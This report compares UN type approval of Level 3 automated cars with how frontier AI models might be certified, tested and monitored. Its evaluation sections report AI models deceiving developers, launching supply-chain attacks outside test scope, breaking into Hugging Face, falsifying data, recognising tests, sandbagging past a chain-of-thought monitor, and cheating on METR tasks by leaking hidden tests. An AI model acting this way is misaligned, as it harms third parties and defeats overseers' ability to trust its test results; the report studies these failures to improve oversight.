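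Suppose that both cars are travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.67 metres per second, and the one ahead brakes at 7 metres per second squared until it stops. Ignoring the time that brakes take to build up force:

- The car ahead stops in 16.67² ÷ (2 × 7) = 19.8 metres.
- The reference driver covers 16.67 × 0.75 = 12.5 metres before braking.
- The reference driver then needs 16.67² ÷ (2 × 6) = 23.1 metres to stop.

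The smallest gap that avoids a collision is 12.5 + 23.1 − 19.8 = 15.8 metres, or about 19.7 metres if braking force builds up as the model specifies. Both figures are below the 26.7 metres that the original text of the regulation required between the cars at this speed. A Level 3 car that has kept the required distance can therefore be expected to avoid hitting a car that brakes this hard.

If another car cuts in and leaves a gap of 12 metres, the collision counts as unpreventable by this standard, because on the simpler calculation the reference driver would hit the car ahead at about 24 km/h. An automated system that reacted in a quarter of a second would need only 7.5 metres and could stop in time. The regulation also requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can, so the reference driver is a minimum, and a system that can react faster has to do better.

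The other model assumes slower reactions but stronger braking. Its driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 to start braking, then brakes at about 7.6 metres per second squared. On the same simple calculation, this driver needs 17.6 metres. A collision that begins with a gap of 17 metres is therefore unpreventable under this model but preventable under the first. Experts can disagree about what a careful person would do even in a task as familiar as braking, but here they differ by less than two metres, and anyone can check the calculation.

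### A wider rule with fewer numbers

The UN's newer regulation on automated driving, which the World Forum adopted on 24 June 2026, relies more on argument. It is to become Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Reports differ on whether the regulation takes effect in July 2026 or January 2027, and the United Nations treaty notice (2026) supports the later date. The notice is dated 30 July 2026 and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027.

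Japan's representative told the World Forum that the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers still have to test. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel text for countries outside the 1958 Agreement that requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The tests are evidence for a safety argument, and the authority judges whether that argument holds.

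The safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A manufacturer might claim that its car handles roadworks safely. The evidence could be tests on 2,000 simulated roadworks and 50 real ones (invented figures). The argument would have to explain why these represent the roadworks the car will encounter, and why the simulator is accurate enough for its results to count as evidence. An assessor can challenge any of the three. Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. For example, it required that the system's driving not cause a collision, but gave no distance or reaction time.

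The standard of the competent and careful driver also becomes less exact. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, may use a modelled driver or some other approach, and need not assume that any one approach is best. A manufacturer could presumably choose the approach that makes its car look best, and the authority would have to detect this.

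Scope probably explains much of the change. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the new regulation "use-case agnostic". Regulation No. 157 could specify gaps and braking rates because it was written for one kind of road. Nobody could set such figures for every bus, lorry and robotaxi on every street.

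This helps the case for AI certification, because it suggests that regulators can do without a complete set of numerical tests when a product's uses are too varied for one. But the new regulation covers only one task, driving, and still uses a comparison with human drivers. There is also no record yet of how well authorities can judge these arguments. In October 2026, before the regulation took effect, the United Kingdom pointed out that it had no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) indicates that the official guidance may not be ready until March 2027.

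### A safety case for a frontier model

AI researchers have already borrowed the format. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. It breaks this claim into narrower ones until each rests on something the developer can test.

This report's own example illustrates the steps. The developer first describes how the harm could happen, such as a person with little skill using the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. The developer then designs a task that stands in for the real attack, such as breaking into a copy of a hospital network. Next, it sets the test conditions, including which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and whether its safety filters are off. Finally, it compares the results with a limit. If the model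 stays below the limit on the tasks for every kind of attack on the list, the developer concludes that the model can't do enough damage to matter.

An auditor can question each step. Suppose that the model fails in all 60 attempts at the copied network. Its chance of success is then probably below 5% per attempt, by the 3/*n* rule for clean records. But if the chance were 5%, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would be almost certain to succeed at least once. The developer would need either far more tests or a good reason to think that real attackers get few attempts.

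The auditor also has to consider whether the tests showed the model's full abilities. Better instructions or tools may bring out abilities that the testers missed, and a model might perform worse on purpose if it can detect that it is being tested. Car examiners faced a similar problem with Volkswagen's diesel engines, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Engineers had written that software and investigators could look for it, but a trained model may contain no such piece of code.

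More fundamentally, the template works mainly from the hazard down to its causes when applied to general-purpose AI. Engineers can also work upwards from a camera because they know what it is for. The internal parts of a large neural network have no assigned purposes, so nobody can go through them one by one and work out what happens if each goes wrong. A developer can still do this for the system around the model, by examining what happens if a filter crashes, a permission is too broad or nobody reads an alert.

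Carmakers are moving towards the same difficulty, as some now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decision. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has asked the UN's experts to consider whether these "end-to-end" systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. If regulators work out how to audit these cars, AI auditors will have a precedent much closer to their own problem.

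### OpenAI's arguments for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

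OpenAI's proposed guidelines for safely training frontier AI cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* gives some of the details. Several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically. The company should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model had contributed to, such as training data for another model, so that it could undo the effects.

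An outsider could audit several of these measures fairly easily. To check the automatic pause, an auditor could trigger an alert, make sure nobody responds and see whether the run stops, much like the test with the false camera signal. The auditor could also plant 300 examples of known misbehaviour and count how many the monitoring system catches. If it catches all of them, it probably misses fewer than 1% of similar cases, though a more capable model may misbehave in ways the examples don't resemble.

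By November OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. It gives models in training no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the isolated environment.

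In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A safety case limited to released products would not have covered this incident.

The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that OpenAI's measures would be enough but thinks that full implementation would greatly improve on current practice. That seems right for the measures that limit what a model can reach, which resemble the permissions and isolation that make an operating domain enforceable. An auditor can test these measures by trying to break them. The guidelines are weaker as a standard for acceptance. OpenAI's test at each stage is whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, and two honest auditors could disagree on the same evidence about what is sufficient, with no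 figure like the 15.8 metres to settle it.

The company seems to recognise this. It has called for international standards that define high-quality evidence and set baselines for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Until such standards exist, its reviewers, mostly its own managers and committees, have to decide for themselves what evidence and safeguards are enough.

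### Substitutes for the reference driver

The nearest equivalent to the careful driver is a careful professional doing the same job. For the hospital tool that drafts discharge letters, experienced doctors could mark letters by colleagues and by the tool without knowing which were which. If the tool made serious errors no more often than the colleagues did, both overall and for every important group of patients, it would meet both of Annex 4's targets. This standard is usable for a product with one job, although the comparison is imperfect because one flaw in the tool could affect every hospital that uses it, while doctors make different mistakes.

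Comparison with a careful professional doesn't work for the underlying model, because no professional writes letters, repairs software and discusses chemistry with millions of people. For some abilities, it is also the wrong test. Showing that a model is no better at designing a weapon than a competent weapons designer would do little to show that the model is safe.

A developer can instead compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI appears to have done this when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi, the model deceived users more often than GPT-6 Astra and was too ready to go ahead without permission. The comparison was useful here, but it relies on the earlier model having been safe enough, and small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. If each release is 5% riskier than the last, and the tests are too imprecise to detect this,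 ten releases will raise the risk by 63%.

Another approach is to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Until a model reaches the threshold, the developer can argue that it isn't able to do serious harm. After that, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will stop people from using the dangerous ability. The two arguments need different evidence, so the auditor should have a good deal of new work when the developer switches from one to the other.

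Test results are often imprecise, which can make it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the threshold is solving half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model solves 27 out of 60, or 45%. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 58%. A developer might report that the model is below the threshold, while a cautious auditor would treat it as having crossed it. The rules should specify before the test how to treat such a result, for example by counting a model as below the threshold only if the whole range is below it.

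It is also unclear which test scores should be acceptable. A Level 3 car's required sensor range can be calculated from its speed and braking distance, but no equation connects a score on hacking tasks with the number of hospitals that will lose their records. If a law set limits on damage and casualties like those in Anthropic's draft bill, somebody would still have to translate them into a test score.

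### A trial with novices

Researchers can compare people who have the model with people who don't, rather than comparing the model with a person. This suits misuse better, because the danger is what the model adds to what a person could already do.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices in biology attempted laboratory work with help from AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The models evidently didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

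The result tells us much less about smaller effects. The percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people in the AI group and 5 of 76 in the internet group, so two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. At the upper end, AI would nearly double the internet group's success rate. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

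The models also dated from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. A human trial of an AI model can be out of date by the time anyone reads it, whereas a Level 3 car's brakes stay the same while the technical service writes its report. The trial recruited novices, and a model that is of little use to a novice might greatly help a trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge.

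Still, it is among the few attempts to measure a human baseline for a severe risk instead of assuming one. An auditor could treat a result like this as some evidence that the tested models didn't make laboratory work easy for beginners. It wouldn't support a claim that the next model is safe, and a developer that used it that way should fail the audit.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

Critics of AI certification can object that a safety argument is only as good as its list of hazards, and nobody can list the hazards of a system that people use for anything. Khlaaf's case for certifying individual uses starts from this point. An auditor who checks every item on a list may not know what is missing from it.

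The objection partly applies to Level 3 approval too, since nobody can list everything that might happen on a motorway. Annex 4 requires the manufacturer to identify the relevant scenarios and explain how it selected them, and the regulation requires the system to manage all situations, including ones nobody thought of. The car can respond to most surprises by braking and prompting the driver to take over, which limits the damage from an incomplete list. A missing hazard is more serious for an AI agent, because some of its tasks have no such fallback.

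Supporters of certification can reply that a safety case need only cover a few severe harms, such as Amodei's four dangers, and can leave bad tax advice and biased hiring to ordinary law. This makes the audit much easier, because experts in biological weapons or network security already know many of the ways those harms could happen.

The reply is partly convincing, but severe harms require much stronger evidence than ordinary ones. Suppose that a developer's argument puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, that an auditor is 99% sure the argument is sound, and that the true chance is one in 100 if it is unsound. The overall chance is then about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the developer's figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so refining the one-in-a-million estimate would barely reduce it. The developer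 would do better to add a safeguard that works even if the argument fails, such as keeping the model away from the equipment it would need to cause a catastrophe.

A short list can also go out of date. A new ability may lead to a listed harm in a way the experts hadn't considered, or to a severe harm that isn't on the list. Regulators could require developers to look for unlisted dangers and reopen the list on a fixed schedule, but an auditor could confirm only that the developers had searched.

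A company that builds a product on someone else's model needs a safety argument for its own use, but part of that argument depends on a model it can't examine. UN regulators face a similar problem with driving systems that carmakers buy from suppliers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom has suggested ways to approve such a system as a separate unit, so that authorities needn't repeat the assessment for every vehicle type. The UK also warned that suppliers might withhold information, that the requirements would be hard to divide and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

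For AI, the developer could make the safety argument about severe dangers, and the hospital or law firm could make the argument about its own use. The developer would have to disclose enough for the hospital or law firm to make its argument, including known weaknesses and the conditions under which the developer's test results hold. A hospital might learn, for example, that the developer had tested the model only in English. It could then test the model with patients who speak other languages, or exclude those patients from the tool's operating domain.

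## Review by outsiders before release

An auditor who reads a safety argument sees mainly what the manufacturer has written down. Level 3 approval therefore also requires a technical service to test the car on a track and then in traffic. Frontier AI developers also let outsiders test their models, and those outsiders have found serious faults. But they test only by invitation, sometimes for only a few days, and they can't stop a release.

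### On the track and on the road

UN Regulation No. 157 sets a minimum programme of track tests, all of which the technical service must perform or witness. The car being tested encounters a stationary car, a motorcycle and a dummy pedestrian in its lane, and then several obstacles one after another. The vehicle ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared or harder until it stops. Another vehicle cuts in, sometimes leaving enough room to avoid a collision and sometimes not.

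The car must also not brake hard for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. A car that braked hard for everything would do well in the obstacle tests but be dangerous on a motorway. AI tests need a similar check, because a model that refused every request would pass any test of misuse.

A manufacturer gains very little by exaggerating its car's detection range, because the technical service tests the declared figure. The service places targets such as a motorcycle at the far edge of the next lane. If the manufacturer has declared 180 metres and the car detects the motorcycle at 170, the figure fails, even though the legal minimum for 130 km/h is 150.

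The authority picks the speeds, bends and target positions, and the car must meet the pass criteria for any combination of these within its operating domain. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to known scenarios, a risk the ITF warns about.

Once the car has passed on the track and the authority has assessed the risk, testing moves to public roads. The authority chooses the routes and times, including difficult places such as tight bends and merging lanes. The testers try to switch the system on in a town, where it must stay off. They must cover all the compulsory situations and record at least 5 hours in heavy congestion and 10 hours in free-flowing traffic, if the system is designed for both, or else continue for at least 16 hours. Nobody may remove data from the record, and a collision during the test also counts as evidence.

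Ten hours at 100 km/h and five at 30 km/h come to 1,150 kilometres, less than a millionth of the distance a fleet might need to drive to demonstrate a low rate of fatal crashes. The road test is much better for finding erratic behaviour, such as braking for no reason, and for identifying which parts of the safety argument the authority should examine more closely.

Much still depends on the testers' judgement. In Applus+ IDIADA's *Safety Assurance in CCAM Systems* (2026), Carlos Lujan, who heads this kind of work at the testing firm, complains that the UN's general method for assessing automated driving requires the technical service to define criteria for each case, and that the final decision always depends on the service's interpretation. The article comes from a project to develop more detailed methods, which gives him a reason to stress the gap. But a testing firm gains little by announcing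 that its verdicts may vary, so the complaint is fairly credible.

### The force of a refusal

If the authority refuses approval, the manufacturer can't sell cars with that system in countries that require approval. The manufacturer can correct the fault and apply again. If it takes the same design to another country, the authority there will already have received notice of the refusal.

Technical services aren't free of commercial pressure, since the manufacturer normally pays their fees. The decision, however, belongs to a government authority.

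A carmaker can also bear a refusal more easily, because it can still sell the same car without the Level 3 system. BMW chose to sell its revised 7 Series that way. An AI developer might have to hold back its whole product, so it would probably fight a refusal much harder.

Refusing to approve a model also does less good if somebody else soon publishes a similar one. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent models with published weights had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An authority that could refuse only closed models would gain a few months, which may be enough time to repair some vulnerable software but won't stop the ability from becoming publicly available.

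### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, includes results from two outside testers. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, looked for deception and sabotage. AISI tested whether the model would stay within the limits of a task and whether it had abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra. For two of them it had high-volume access to the model's chain of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons towards an answer. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, had done so in 36 of 100.

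Apollo didn't treat this apparent two-hundredfold improvement as a real one. In 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Given this level of awareness and how little time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

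AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no attack could reach a real target. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious action outside the exercise. In some runs it invented identities to deceive developers and get harmful code into an open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the code reaches everyone who installs the software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra took malicious action outside the exercise in only 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions evidently reduce this behavior a lot, but an office agent will often get vague ones.

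OpenAI's own comparison was more favourable. The company re-ran 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation, and its monitor flagged seriously unwanted behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Both results can be right, because ordinary coding gives a model few opportunities to attack a software project, while AISI designed its exercise around such an opportunity. Outside testers are valuable partly because they look for faults where the developer's own tests don't.

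AISI's time was limited too, and it couldn't finish testing how well monitors could oversee Astra when the model worked as an agent. Under type approval, an unfinished compulsory test delays the sale, but OpenAI could release Astra without waiting. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing unflattering results about its product, but no authority had to decide whether those results were good enough.

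### Testing by permission

The private evaluator METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day the model's limited release began. METR had far more access than an ordinary customer, including the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to questions about risk.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said that it changed no conclusions as a result and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

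A technical service also keeps a carmaker's secrets, but it sends its report to the approval authority, so the people who make the decision still see any unfavorable findings. METR had no such authority to report to. A law could fix this fairly easily by requiring evaluators to send a regulator their full report, regardless of what the public sees.

Government institutes don't need developers' money but do need access to their unreleased models. AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 as voluntary. Another difficulty, according to ITF, is that public authorities have to build up expertise in automated driving while the private sector holds most of the skills. The same is probably true of frontier AI.

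Governments can still apply pressure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company showed the US government its plans before the limited release in June. The government's request delayed general release without a formal refusal, but a company can decline such a request.

### When the product recognises the test

Access and time are of little use if the product behaves differently during the test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its cars that recognised emissions tests. The software relied on signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by driving the cars in normal traffic with portable measuring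 equipment.

Regulators responded by making the tests less predictable. Within days, the agency told carmakers it might test their cars under other conditions drivers could expect in normal use. The EU, which had already been preparing an on-road emissions test, applied it to new types of car from September 2017. An EU law in force since September 2020 also allows the European Commission to check cars already on the market, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

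Regulation No. 157 similarly requires testers to keep visible changes to the test car to a minimum, because other drivers may drive differently around a car if they notice it is being tested.

AI models now often recognise tests without anyone having programmed them to. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that signs of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run. Apollo's figures for Astra are higher, but they come from a different model and different tests, so they don't show that the rise continued. All these figures count only awareness that the model puts into words, so they may miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

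The test environment can reveal to an AI system where it is being tested. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox on its research platform and took precautions to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI and one of the human operators by name, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model that suspects it is being tested can look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly noticed flaws in it. If Astra attacked only when it had good reason to think the targets were fake, the test overstates the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope, so a mistaken belief that nothing is real could be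 dangerous too.

The closest parallel to the Volkswagen case would be a model hiding a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, this isn't evidence that it would sandbag on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably, which weakens any safety argument based on a low test score.

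OpenAI's re-run of internal coding tasks is the closest equivalent to a road test. It starts from real work instead of an invented scenario, although another model simulates the tools' responses. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI had a model compare pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and pick the real one. The model wrongly chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs, so the method helps but doesn't eliminate the problem.

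METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI caught it. If the next model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Such a model could look exactly like a safer one from the outside. METR thinks telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

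### One model, three scores

Outsiders also have to agree on what a result means. METR often expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

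| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|
| As a failure, which is its usual rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |

A model's success rate can depend on how the tester scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts 10 long tasks, solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester drops the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%.

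How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about hacking should be more careful about doing so, because a model that breaks into its own test environment has shown that it can find and exploit a weakness.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, partly because other test scores shared by OpenAI didn't show the model far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion may well be correct, but it relied partly on the developer's own numbers.

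Other testers have had the same trouble. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a set of hacking tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get around the rules. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, searched its past records and found models that had looked up solutions on the internet. AISI has staff read the records of its published capability tests to check that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. This works as long as the staff recognise the cheating.

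Refusals can cause similar confusion. On one set of questions about practical obstacles to making a biological weapon, Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right ones. OpenAI's warning threshold, based on experts' answers, is 80%. OpenAI used the higher score and, after considering its other tests, applied its safeguards for high biological capability. That was sensibly cautious, but another developer could publish the lower score and report that its model was below the threshold.

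Scores also depend on how much computing power the tester allows. AISI found that giving agents more of it changed their measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A car's detection range, by contrast, doesn't grow with the technical service's budget. An AI regulator would therefore have to set the scoring rules and the amount of computing power before testing, and might have to raise that amount as computing gets cheaper for attackers.

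### When the outsiders should arrive

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the systems of real companies during tests, as did OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face. A review just before sale comes too late to prevent harm that a model might cause while its developer is still testing it.

Outside testers can also cause harm. Agents acted against real people in the July evaluation, which AISI's *Incident Report* describes as routine. According to the technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the attempts from 25 to 28 July were unsuccessful and AISI knows of no real-world harm. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack.

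Regulation No. 157 requires a car to pass tests on a closed track before it is tested on roads with other drivers. A similar order would help AI testers, who could start with a sealed network and open it only for models that had stayed within scope. AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations and says more work remains.

An authority could send reviewers in at three points. The first is before training, when there is no model to test and they could inspect only the developer's precautions. They might check whether the training computers are isolated, who receives alerts and whether someone can stop the run at night. Nobody can be sure in advance which abilities the training will produce, so permission at this stage would mean only that the developer could probably contain a bad result.

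A model could be checked just before internal use, when it is ready to test and employees are about to connect it to the company's code and tools. OpenAI introduced a check of this kind for Astra. The model had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most employees could use it as a coding agent. But OpenAI decides whether its own models pass. The check would also come too late for a model that did damage halfway through training, so a regulator might need to require tests at intervals during the run.

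Before sale, reviewers can examine the finished safeguards, including the filters and the limits on who gets access. This review would still be necessary, because some customers will attack those safeguards and others will connect the model to tools the developer never considered.

Repeating a full examination at every stage would be slow. If each took 30 days and a developer produced four models a year, three reviews per model would take 360 days. The earlier reviews would have to be narrower, much as a permit to test a prototype on public roads requires less than approval to sell the finished car. If a regulator could do only one thorough review, the best stage for it would depend on the danger, probably internal use for loss of control and sale for misuse by customers.

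### What the law requires now

The EU has the broadest powers over general-purpose models among the Western governments considered here. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

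Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold of computing power, which may be before its training is finished. But they don't need the Commission's approval before release, so the Act is closer to the American system of vehicle recalls than to type approval.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 is a transparency law like those in California and New York. Two California bills from 2025 concern outside reviewers. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and offered some protection in court to developers that obtained a certificate. AB 1405, as introduced, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. Neither proposal made a certificate a condition of release.

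The White House accord of September 2026 includes a voluntary commitment to outside auditors. None of these American measures requires approval before release, and neither does the EU's Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval if Congress passed it.

China comes closer to requiring approval in advance. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, and in practice they wait for clearance before launching. The process focuses on the content a service produces, including political content, and much less on whether the model could hack into a power company's systems.

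Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could watch training and internal use over months, which would address Apollo's complaint about time and METR's about access. But the company can usually end the arrangement, so the evaluator may hesitate to report the worst findings. A law could protect the evaluator's access and require the company to wait for the evaluator's verdict before release.

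## Recording and reporting what happens in use

Testers see a product for days or weeks before release, so some faults will appear only once people use it. Investigators then need a record of what happened, and somebody has to read it. A Level 3 car carries a small recorder, and its manufacturer has to report serious problems. AI developers often keep far more data than carmakers, but in the largest agent incident so far, another company noticed the damage first.

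### What the driving data recorder stores

In the United Nations text, the driving data recorder has the narrow purpose of letting investigators determine how the driver and the system interacted. It stores a list of events instead of a continuous recording of the journey.

The recorder logs when the driver switches the system on or off, and whether they switched it off with the off switch, the steering wheel or a pedal. It also logs each transition demand with one of eight reasons, such as a planned exit, a system failure or a driver who has unbuckled. It records emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, minimum risk manoeuvres and severe failures. The car must also record when it reduces or ignores the driver's input, which it may do if that input would cause a crash.

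Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within one second and a link to the software version in use. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres in a second, so if several events share a timestamp, the record must show their order.

Suppose that a car hits a barrier and its recorder holds these entries:

- 13:40:02, system activated
- 14:03:09, transition demand, unplanned event
- 14:03:18, system deactivated by steering
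- 14:03:20, collision detected

The driver had been in control for only about two seconds at the moment of impact. A court would probably want to know why the car demanded a takeover at that moment, but the recorder's data can't show this because it doesn't include what the cameras captured. A separate device, the event data recorder, captures details such as speed and braking around a crash. If the car has one, investigators must be able to read the control events from the 30 seconds before the crash alongside that data.

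In cars and vans, the entries must survive an impact as severe as those in the UN's crash tests. Investigators must be able to read them through the standard diagnostic port, even if the car has lost its main power supply. The manufacturer has to protect the data against tampering, including deletion.

National and regional law governs who may see the data. Where the law requires it, data retrieved with the crash data must omit the date, the time and anything else that identifies the car or its owner. Investigators then see only how many seconds before the crash each event occurred.

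When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest entries first. The regulation sets no minimum capacity, but according to a footnote, regulators were considering 2,500 timestamps for six months of use, or about 14 a day, based on one country's study. A simple motorway trip might produce three entries (activation, transition demand and deactivation), so 14 would cover four or five trips. At an assumed 50 bytes per entry, six months of entries would take up 125 kilobytes, much less than a typical phone photograph.

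So little data is enough because the recorder has to answer a question with two possible answers, the driver or the system.

### From single events to a fleet

One car's recorder can't reveal a fault that appears once in every 10,000 journeys. The manufacturer has to compare many cars to find it, and the UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving requires this. Manufacturers must also report what they find, according to UN News. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that the draft required reports of "critical and significant occurrences".

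These reports are supposed to lead to repairs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed clearer wording in April 2026 on how monitoring and reporting connect to analysis, system updates and continuous improvement. Suppose 40 cars in a fleet issue late transition demands at the same kind of roadworks, and every driver takes over in time. No single driver would have much reason to complain, but the manufacturer could see the pattern, correct the software and check whether the late demands stop.

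Nobody knows how well this will work, since the regulation isn't in force yet. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described safety assessment in use as conceptual and not yet operational. Periodic vehicle inspections were not designed for automated driving, and an EU-funded project called CERTAIN was still working out what a monitoring system should do. An AI regulator could therefore borrow the design, but would have no evidence that it prevents accidents.

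### A recorder for an AI agent

Most entries in a car's recorder have a rough equivalent for an AI agent, but an agent's record would also need some entries that a car's does not.

| Entry in the car | Possible entry for an agent |
|---|---|
| System activated | Task started, with the instruction and the account that gave it |
| Transition demand and reason | Request for a person's approval, and the reason |
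| Driver override | A person stops the agent or changes its plan |
| Emergency manoeuvre | A safety filter blocks an action |
| Severe failure | A tool fails, or the agent loses part of its working memory |
| Software version | Versions of the model, its standing instructions and its tools |
| None | Each tool call that changes something, with the permission that allowed it |
| None | Messages to and from other agents |

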